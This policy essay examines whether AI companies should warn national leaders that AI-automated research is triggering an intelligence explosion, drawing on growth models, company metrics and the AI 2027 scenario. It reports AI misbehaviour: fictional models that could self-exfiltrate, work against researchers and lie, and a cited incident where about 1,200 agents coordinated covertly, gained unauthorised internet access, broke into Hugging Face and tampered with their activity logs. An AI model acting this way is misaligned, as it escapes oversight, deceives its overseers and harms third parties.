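# Should an AI company warn national leaders that an intelligence explosion is beginning?

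## What would the company be telling a national leader?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers. It is now a practical matter, because OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals use their AI systems for a growing share of the research that produces the next ones. One of these companies may conclude that the loop has started, and few people outside it would be able to tell. The company would have to decide whether to warn the head of government, how early to do it, and whether to warn anyone else. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a company in that position, and a September 2026 policy paper was written for heads of government.

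AI companies usually speak of "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. An intelligence explosion does not strictly require full autonomy. Research could speed up enormously while people still chose the goals and approved the results, so a company might have something to tell a president well before its AI could do the research alone.

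### How the loop works

AI improves when companies use more computing power or when researchers find better software, which includes model designs, training methods, data, and the tools around a finished model. Better software needs no new factories, so software could improve much faster than chips do. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, therefore holds the stock of chips fixed and works out how far software alone could improve AI once AI can do all of the research.

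Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has trained a system able to do a researcher's job can therefore use the training chips to run many copies. In early 2025, Forethought estimated that this would probably mean hundreds of thousands of copies at once, rising to many millions within a few years. The copies look for software improvements. Each improvement makes a copy better at research or reduces the computing power it needs, so the same chips can run a larger or more capable research workforce, which finds the next improvement sooner. The first such systems might be inefficient. If each needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. Further efficiency gains would reduce the computation needed.

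Diminishing returns have the opposite effect, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Forethought uses a toy model to show how the two effects combine. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last, which Forethought calls a fizzle. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and the requirement keeps growing by half each time, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and the next doubling takes a little over a month. Taken literally, the model reaches infinite efficiency eight months after the start. Physical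 limits would prevent that, though perhaps only after enormous gains.

So progress accelerates if each doubling of software takes less than twice the research effort of the one before. Forethought measures this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, so doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. Growth is exponential if *r* is exactly 1. The fizzle in the toy model corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6 and the explosion to about 1.7.

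Nobody knows which side of 1 real AI research will be on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought draws on these estimates and, after allowing for gains that such efficiency measures miss, arrives at roughly 1 to 4. But the estimates come from years when researchers had more chips every year. If the number of chips stays fixed, Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2, which is compatible with either outcome. Companies will keep buying chips, which makes an explosion somewhat more likely than it would be with a fixed number.

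An intelligence explosion that fizzled out would still be worth telling a leader about. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. By Forethought's rough comparison, that is close to the recent yearly rate of AI progress from all causes, including chips, but the new progress would start from systems that could already do AI research.

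### What could slow it down

Adding AI researchers does not add chips for their experiments. If past software progress came mostly from ever bigger experiments, and only a little from clever people, a million AI researchers could spend much of their time waiting for chips. Forethought replies that better software makes each experiment need less computing power, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of its GPT-4 model from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because each past increase in computing power also made new easy discoveries possible, and this would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed.

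Training time could also slow the loop. A leading model can take months to train, and a loop that waits that long for each generation cannot double every week. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, or improve finished models without retraining them. Forethought expects long training runs to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but leaves the question open.

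The most visible limit today on how much AI speeds up research is the work that AI does badly. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on work AI cannot speed up, even instantaneous coding only doubles their output. It would therefore be a mistake to read much into Anthropic's statement that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa, who examined what that figure implies for research, treats non-coding work as a possible hard limit on the gain.

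It is harder still to estimate how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster, and estimates differ widely. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research's response to Anthropic's claims about its Claude Mythos model, guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implied that they would have to work nearer forty times as fast. The president's advisers could therefore conclude from the same observation about staff productivity that the company is close to doubling the pace of progress or nowhere near it, depending on which estimate they adopt.

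### How much of the research AI does now

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did 26% of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Campbell (2026) reported it in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Research is not necessarily 26% faster as a result, because the tasks that companies hand over first may be the ones that mattered least to the pace.

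In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, using a computer.) People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

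OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved watching over a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If failure at any one step can stop a research project, the agents' weakness at writing inference code matters more than their skill at watching over training runs.

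Both companies chose what to count. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic with access to internal data and about fifteen of its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively guessed AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the gain came from AI helping human researchers. The nonprofit Globaia reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most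 important parts of training a model.

Taken at face value, those numbers put Anthropic's progress multiplier, the factor by which AI help speeds up its research, at about 1.8. Compressing years of progress into months would take a multiplier of about ten. METR, an outside evaluator, saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Still, a doubling of pace shows only that AI speeds up research. Whether the speed-up feeds on itself depends on *r*, and a one-off gain looks much the same as the start of an intelligence explosion in a single year's data.

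### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, then runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would follow, both on timing and on whether growth would be explosive at all. University researchers were more sceptical than those at the companies.

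The sample leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and others through personal recommendation. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore not an estimate of opinion in the field. The split between companies and universities is harder to interpret, because company staff see systems that outsiders do not, but also work in places where belief in rapid progress is almost a condition of employment.

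Events since then have supported the shared part of the forecast. In 2025, some of those interviewed said current systems could handle software tasks of one or two hours. A year later, OpenAI was reporting success on some research tasks that take days. This does not affect the doubters' main argument, which is about what happens afterwards. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet hold that diminishing returns or more basic constraints will prevent systems beyond human understanding from arriving rapidly, however good AI becomes at individual tasks. In the terms used above, they expect *r* to be below 1 or to fall below it soon. Forethought's analysts think an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI research becomes fully automatic and nobody intervenes, but they say they cannot be confident.

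A company would be telling a leader both what it has measured and what it predicts. It can show how much of its research AI does and, less reliably, how much faster the work goes as a result. Its prediction that the process will keep accelerating is a judgement, and its own researchers may disagree about it.

### Whom to tell, when, and how much

The company could privately brief the head of government and a few officials, or disclose the information publicly, including to citizens, legislators and outside researchers. Between these options, it could tell regulators, allied governments, rival companies or independent evaluators such as METR. The choice matters because outsiders may have little other information. Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities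 for internal use. Most often, they reasoned that a company would not want to give its competitors these abilities and would earn more by using its chips for research than for serving customers. Others thought that companies would have to release the systems because they needed revenue. The group's most common concerns were concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, and almost all of them favoured some form of transparency.

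Timing is difficult because the two futures look the same at first. In Forethought's illustration, the first doubling after full automation takes a month in both cases. With *r* at 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With *r* at 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, therefore take about ten months in one case and ten and a half weeks in the other. An *r* of 3 is above Forethought's best-guess range for fixed chips, but even at 2, the top of that range, five doublings take only twelve weeks. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a company that waited for a similar assessment before speaking could find that most of the process was already over. Disclosing early means speaking before outsiders can see any effects, with a real chance of being wrong. Several researchers have proposed warning indicators to reduce that chance.

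A company that warns a leader must also decide how much to say, and Anthropic has already faced a version of that decision. Its public report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under twofold and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers a calmer picture than the company's own staff had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed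 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic then let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A head of government could demand to see that evidence in private, but it might not settle much, because METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers had all seen it and were still uncertain what it showed.

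## Why would a company tell the president, or keep quiet?

The most detailed published answer is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI takes over research at an invented American company, OpenBrain, during 2027. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, joined to make the text readable. They and their co-authors intended the scenario as a forecast and wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. According to the scenario's website, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. None of this can show how a real company would behave, but *AI 2027* gives reasons for what OpenBrain does, and readers can judge those reasons without believing the plot.

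In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain briefs the government in February 2027, which is still two months away as of December 2026. The AI 2027 team never treated that date as firm. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were later, and in July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for fully automated coding by a year and a half. So far, real progress is not far behind the scenario. OpenBrain's AI makes the search for better algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027, while METR's October figures put Anthropic's progress multiplier at roughly 1.8. The comparison is loose because the scenario counts only better algorithms, while METR looked at how quickly whole models improved.

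### How the president gets involved in *AI 2027*

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to copy itself onto other computers and survive there if it escaped. The company cites this danger as a reason not to release the model, which it would rather use for research anyway. About 250 people officially know what Agent-2 can do: 200 company employees and 50 government officials, including 15 from the White House. Chinese spies inside the company also know.

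In February of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Some White House officials already know about the model, so the company mainly gains a chance to explain it in its own terms. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse at it than the best humans, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and a staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The president's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds stricter security terms to OpenBrain's defence contract. Soon afterwards China steals the model, and the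 White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team.

Briefing the president has little downside for OpenBrain at first, but the conditions grow. By May the president has seen an early version of the next model, Agent-3, and the contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on the company's models. Some employees lose their access or their jobs, including foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers, who are seen as potential whistleblowers. America's allies remain uninformed. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the promise doesn't cover models it uses only internally.

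In July, OpenBrain's American rivals realise that they can no longer compete and push for immediate regulation to slow it down. They fail because the president is already on OpenBrain's side. By August, AI is making OpenBrain's research about 25 times as fast, and the mood among the officials who know is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. They draw up plans to take the rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger. They would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The president has also begun to worry about whether the AIs are loyal, but OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient.

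In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its latest model, Agent-4, is working against them. In October, a whistleblower gives their memo about it to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive and drops the idea only after employees protest. It then expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, who manage the company together, and tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control.

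OpenBrain was open with the president for months about how capable its AI was, but this did not protect the company from a leak or from losing much of its independence. The leak was about whether anyone could trust the AI, and OpenBrain had given the president false reassurance about that.

From here the story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. China, three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees. Agent-4's successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. By 2030 the AIs no longer need people, and they kill almost everyone.

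In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers join the company and help prove that Agent-4 has been lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close the most advanced projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, and it must approve any change to the rules governing the AI's behaviour. During the 2028 election campaign, its members must decide who may use a superhuman political adviser. They give both parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because someone might blow the whistle otherwise.

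Humanity survives in this version, but ten to twenty people control the AI, and voters hear about the committee only in passing. The AI Futures Project does not recommend either ending as a plan, although it thinks slowing down was the better choice. In both endings, the committee exists because the White House had a contract with OpenBrain that it could expand after the leak, and Congress had nothing comparable.

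### Why the authors expect the company to tell

When the scenario came out in April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* why any president would grasp what was happening. He suggested that a president who saw a demonstration of an AI office worker might just expect a better office worker in two years. Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors were unsure, but that they expected the president to understand partly because the company would decide to alert him. It would frighten him with demonstrations of what could happen, then lobby him for help.

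Kokotajlo's main reason for telling the president is the risk that he finds out some other way, perhaps from a whistleblower. Kokotajlo conceded that a company might manage to keep the secret, but a president caught by surprise might be angry enough to crack down hard on the company or nationalize it. The president matters most because, in the scenario, only the executive branch can stop OpenBrain in time. Kokotajlo and colleagues regard Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed.

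The company could also gain from telling the president. A friendly president could cut red tape, help with security, block state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. Alexander added that AI might become very unpopular because of job losses and disputes over art and copyright. In the story, OpenBrain's net approval falls to around minus 40. A company in that position would want the president to protect it from hostile legislation, and Alexander told Patel that the way to win him over would be to play up national security.

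The fear of surprise is the stronger argument because it applies to any company with something to hide, whatever the president's politics. The argument from help is weaker because companies can get help without disclosing anything about their own research. In May 2026 the White House was about to issue an executive order on AI security. The order would have set up a clearinghouse for sharing information about software vulnerabilities, but would not have required companies to submit their models for inspection. Tech Policy Press, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks each spoke with the president between a Wednesday night and the following morning. The president was already withdrawing the order by the time executives were preparing to fly to Washington for the signing. Access to him was valuable, and nothing in the account suggests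 that anyone got it by disclosing automated research.

A company that hopes for government help also has a reason to choose what it tells the president. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander predicts that hacking will be among the first AI skills to alarm governments. A company that wants faster permits and weaker rivals will naturally talk about Chinese hackers and America's lead. It has less reason to dwell on the possibility that it is losing control of its own systems, because a president who took that seriously might tell it to stop. Even if the company accurately reported that AI progress was accelerating, the president might still draw the conclusion that suited the company.

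Kokotajlo offered all this as a prediction rather than advice. When Patel asked whether it was good or bad that the president and the companies should be on the same side, he answered, "I think it's bad," and said that policy opinions would come later. He did later tell 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that part of the motive for writing the scenario was to "wake up the world", but he was warning about the alliance between company and president. He wants companies to tell the public too.

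### The bargain between the White House and the company

A briefing gives the president information that he can use against the company. Kokotajlo told Patel that he thought the White House could threaten to take control through executive orders and the Defense Production Act, and the chief executive could threaten to fight the orders in court and in public. He thought both sides would then see that a deal was better than a public struggle and sign a contract setting out who decided what. The scenario's Oversight Committee is an arrangement of this kind, made up of the president's appointees, the chief executive and his people. It votes on the largest questions, including what goals to give a superintelligent AI.

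The president and the company each accept a share of control, as the parties do in most out-of-court settlements, because a fight would be damaging and its result uncertain. The size of each share depends on how well each side could do in the fight. The president has the law and the security services, while the company has expertise, staff whom the government cannot easily replace, and a better idea of what its AI can do. Kokotajlo gave this gap in knowledge as one reason he did not expect the government to end up with total control. In the story, the employees' protest saves the chief executive's job, which shows that some of the company's bargaining power comes from its staff.

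The deal has a downside for everyone outside it, because they may not learn what the company has built. A lawsuit over an emergency order would inform judges, legislators and voters through filings, testimony and headlines, whereas a contract can settle the same dispute privately. The company's threat to sue influences the bargain, but if the bargain succeeds, the courts never hear the case. Much the same happens in the slower ending, when the president closes the five trailing projects. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the rivals' leaders could have sued or held out for enormous payments. Instead, they accept token payments and places in the merged company.

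Such a bargain may not last, because each side would have a respectable excuse for breaking it and would know that the other had one too. According to the scenario, an executive could tell himself that he must act before the president demands personal loyalty from the AIs. A president could tell himself that nobody voted for the chief executive, and that he should reassert democratic authority first and work out the details later.

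Something like the start of this process happened in the summer of 2026, over a framework for testing advanced models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent edits. The administration then announced that it had finished the framework but, according to Fortune (2026), did not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The stakes were far lower than in *AI 2027*, and companies routinely comment on draft rules. Still, the companies it would affect helped write the framework, and the public could not read the result.

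### Why a company might say nothing

The most obvious motive for silence is fear of the public's reaction. In the story, disapproval of OpenBrain exceeds approval by 35 points even before the leak, and afterward many legislators say their top priority is stopping AI. A company that announced an intelligence explosion could expect some of this hostility immediately. It could also expect competitors to copy whatever had worked, or to ask the government to restrain the leading company, as OpenBrain's rivals do in July.

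Some people have argued for secrecy on safety grounds. Kokotajlo told Patel that he used to share a traditional view among AI safety researchers that a responsible company should publish little, reach human-level AI first, and then use its lead to make the technology safe. Publishing would shorten that lead and help less careful developers. He has since lost faith that any company would use its lead this way, because many people at the companies either think the problem is minor or expect to solve it without slowing down. Executives may still sincerely believe the older argument, which also suits their commercial interests. OpenBrain uses the danger of its AI as a reason not to tell outsiders about it, although safety researchers had worried that automating AI research inside companies would leave outsiders unable to follow what was happening.

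These motives mostly support telling the president in private. To keep the secret from him as well, a company would need to fear what he would do or whom he would tell.

A company has reason to fear both how the president would respond and whom he would tell. A president who understood the news might order a halt, take over the company, or impose security rules that slowed it down. Security rules are the most likely response. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies could make theft harder by separating their research teams and strictly limiting access to model weights, but had largely chosen not to because it would put them at a disadvantage against rivals. A government that learned what was at stake would probably require such measures. The fictional president also takes advice from leaders of the technology industry, and the real one took calls in May from Musk and Zuckerberg, who both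 run companies that compete in AI. An executive could reasonably doubt that the news would stay secret.

### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation shows how these motives trade off. The numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose the company gains 10 from secrecy, because it can work for some months without interference, but loses 60 if the president finds out and cracks down. If the company tells him, it gains 5 from his help and loses 8 from his conditions, for a net value of −3. Let *p* be the chance that he would find out anyway. Silence is then worth 10 − 60*p* on average. Telling is better when this is less than −3, which happens once *p* exceeds 13/60, or about 22%. The company therefore keeps quiet if the chance of discovery is 10%, when silence is worth 4, but tells him if the chance is 30%, when silence is worth −8.

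With these numbers, the conditions hurt the company more than the help benefits it. The company still tells the president, because it accepts that certain loss to avoid the risk of a larger one from a crackdown. More generally, the company does better by telling the president when the probability of a crackdown if it keeps quiet is above a threshold. That threshold is the value of secrecy plus the harm from the conditions minus the value of the help, all divided by the harm from the crackdown.

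| Change to the example | Telling pays once the chance of discovery passes |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Crackdown costs 30 instead of 60 | 43% |
| Crackdown costs 120 | 11% |
| Help is worth 12 instead of 5 | 10% |
| Conditions cost 20 instead of 8 | 42% |
| Secrecy is worth 25 instead of 10 | 47% |
| President ignores the briefing: no help, no conditions | 17% |

If help were worth 18 or more, the company would tell the president even if he could never find out otherwise. If the crackdown did the company less than 13 in harm, it would never tell him. The last row of the table addresses part of Patel's objection. A president who is unmoved by the demonstration neither helps the company nor demands anything of it, and he cannot easily complain later that nobody told him. Telling him is then slightly more attractive than in the original example, provided he understood enough of the briefing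 and remembers it.

The chance of discovery is probably higher than executives would like to think. OpenBrain's inner circle includes 200 people from the company. If each of them independently had a one-in-800 chance of going to the White House, the chance that at least one would go is about 22%, enough to reach the threshold. The risk also builds over time, since a 3% chance of discovery each month adds up to about 24% over nine months. A company can lower the risk by telling fewer staff or by removing those most likely to talk, as OpenBrain's project does in May. Legal protection for whistleblowers raises it.

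The president can make disclosure more likely by punishing concealment harshly, or less likely by imposing heavy conditions on companies that come forward. Anthropic's experience in 2026 may have taught other companies to expect heavy conditions. It shared its Mythos model with the government, and in May Fortune (2026) described the administration as running an ad hoc licensing process for that model alone. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its most advanced models. Five Democratic senators later cited the directive in a letter criticising the administration's "unpredictable approach", Fortune reported. Anthropic had disclosed what a model could do, which is different from announcing an intelligence explosion, but an executive at another company would probably notice that cooperating had given Anthropic little protection.

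### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that a company is safe from a crackdown if it tells the president. If the briefing had a 10% chance of provoking one, the threshold would rise by ten percentage points, to about 32%. A company should therefore estimate how much telling the president would reduce the risk. In *AI 2027*, telling him reduces it for eight months, until the leak. A briefing that left out the worst news might protect the company for even less time, because the president could later discover that the company had withheld it.

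The decision also depends on how close a company's rivals are. The original scenario gives OpenBrain a comfortable lead, with rivals three to nine months behind. By early 2026 the AI Futures Project saw several companies competing for first place, and in its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. A close rival makes secrecy harder to keep, since it will soon see similar results in its own laboratories and can guess what the leader has. It may also brief the president first and ask for the same favours, including help against competitors. These are both reasons to tell the president early. However, a company with a one-month lead also has more to lose if the president imposes conditions that delay it by a few weeks, or if his advisers leak what it tells them.

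A company's alignment researchers, chief executive and investors would also value secrecy differently, and a crackdown that ruined the chief executive might leave the researchers better off. Alexander concluded from the scenario that safety would depend on company leaders, the alignment team and the willingness of ordinary employees to protest, because events would move too fast for legislation. The executives and defence officials who decide what the president hears would also decide whether to slow down, and the AI Futures Project notes that they would lose a great deal of power if they did.

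Finally, the model includes only the company's gains and losses, so it counts as help if the president slows down a more careful competitor or blocks a law that most voters want. A company could estimate every number correctly, act on the result, and end up in the private alliance that Kokotajlo expects and thinks is bad.

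## What could a leader do with an early warning?

The public has an interest in the president hearing in time, even though a company might tell him for selfish reasons. Unlike companies, governments can hunt foreign spies, make and verify agreements with rival states, order every company to slow down at once, and prepare the country for cyberattacks, pandemics and job losses. Most of these measures take a long time to set up, so a leader who hears late may be unable to carry them out.

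The fullest version of this case is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026), which urges governments to begin preparing before anyone knows whether an explosion will happen. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for research behind modern AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic are also authors, so senior people at two of the companies most likely to be able to give such a warning have asked governments to get the information themselves.

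### How much time there might be

Chan and colleagues think AI will do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They estimate the size of this AI workforce from OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens per research run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing power than current systems do.

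The timetable matters more to a president. Chan and colleagues average published estimates of *r*, the measure of whether software progress speeds up or slows down, and of related quantities across three fields of AI research. On their figures, once AI does all the research, the first doubling of software quality would take about four and a half months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be a little over twice as fast after ten and a half months, five times as fast after fifteen, and more than ten times as fast after seventeen. At ten times the speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

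Most of the acceleration comes at the end. A president warned on the day research became fully automatic would have about seventeen months before the tenfold point. If the company waited until the pace had visibly doubled, he would have less than seven months.

The seventeen-month figure is too uncertain for anyone to plan to the month. For two of the three fields, the plausible range for *r* extends below 1, and these estimates, like Forethought's, come from years when chip supplies were growing. If the computing power that experiments need grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth co-wrote both this paper and the earlier Forethought analysis, so the paper is not an independent check on it. Still, seventeen months is a useful figure to compare with the time governments need.

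### What the September paper asks for

Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion would bring the dangers of advanced AI, from engineered viruses to mass unemployment, sooner and leave less time to deal with them. Automating the research would also remove the people who might notice that something was wrong. They cite an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board. The agents gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own activity. Courts, legislatures and rival states might also lose their ability to restrain a powerful actor if a modest lead in AI let it vastly outthink them.

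Their first group of recommendations is about finding out what is happening inside the companies. They want governments to consider requiring the companies to send standard reports to officials and outside auditors.

| What officials need to know | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| How likely an explosion is | How far computing power, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes such as training runs hold back progress; how research spending divides between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers |
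| Whether one has begun | The share of research contributions that AI produces; the pace of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency |
| Whether people are still in control | How the company decides to expand internal deployment; where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions; how people oversee it; incidents involving internal systems |

Governments could go further and have outsiders test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or place auditors inside the companies. American nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already work similarly. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose AI is best at AI research. With all this information, a government would depend much less on a chief executive deciding to warn it.

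The second group of measures would steer or slow AI development. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, limit how quickly capabilities increase, and arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research workloads. They could require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. They could also use tax breaks, prizes and computing power to favour safety research and medicine. With other countries, they could share incident reports, prepare ways to verify agreements, and run war games to reduce the risk of unintended conflict.

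The third group, for coping with the results, includes emergency plans for job losses, international crises and loss of control, along with better medical defences against AI-enabled biological threats. It also covers the government's own use of AI. Chan and colleagues want officials' AI systems to obey the law, and citizens to have AI tools good enough to detect and contest abuses.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is intended partly for heads of government, according to a summary by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which co-published it. The paper offers them many options but few specifics. It mostly recommends that policymakers "consider" or "develop" measures, and it gives no number for the proposed speed limit. This vagueness probably made it easier for people from rival companies to sign, but it leaves the hardest choices to whoever receives the warning.

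### The four powers and their lead times

Chan and colleagues say that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. They do not give a separate figure for each, but the lead times differ considerably.

**Countering espionage.** A company can vet its staff and secure its model weights, but it has no counterintelligence service and cannot rebuild its hardware supply chain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that foreign components could let China spy on or sabotage American data centres, and that bringing production home "will take years". Vetting and access rules could perhaps start within months. A late warning does more harm here than almost anywhere else, because nobody can recall stolen weights. In the *AI 2027* scenario, even a briefing in February comes too late to stop China stealing the model.

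**Preparing the country.** In cybersecurity, AI could help defenders about as fast as it helps attackers, although organisations are often slow to act on what they learn. Pandemics are harder to defend against because a virus copies itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. AI that can design vaccines will be of limited help if AI that can design viruses arrives before the factories and stockpiles are ready. Support for people who lose their jobs needs legislation and money. The country would want most of these defences even if the intelligence explosion never came.

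**Ordering a slowdown.** A company that slows down alone may be overtaken by its rivals, but a government could require all of them to slow down together. Some of the companies seem to want such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare in August 2026 that a thousand AI company employees had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. An order could take effect quickly if the government already had the legal power and knew which data centres to watch. Otherwise, the president would have to obtain that power and information during the explosion, and a pause would protect people much less if a company had already built a dangerous system by the time it began.

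Even a slowdown ordered promptly might be too short. Kokotajlo put America's lead over China at about six months, so a president determined to stay ahead could slow down by only a few months. He told 80,000 Hours, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that making a superhuman AI share human values would probably take more than a year.

A president could get more time than the lead allows by **making a deal with a rival state**. The deal would need verification, because otherwise each side would have to assume the other was cheating. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research and policy changes made now can make later agreements less burdensome and ease the security concerns about them, though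 he expects severe political resistance to detailed rules on AI in weapons. Researchers from China and the West have begun to discuss what a limit might cover. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Pan, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine a 2024 proposal that no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. They note that there is no settled definition of meaningful approval.

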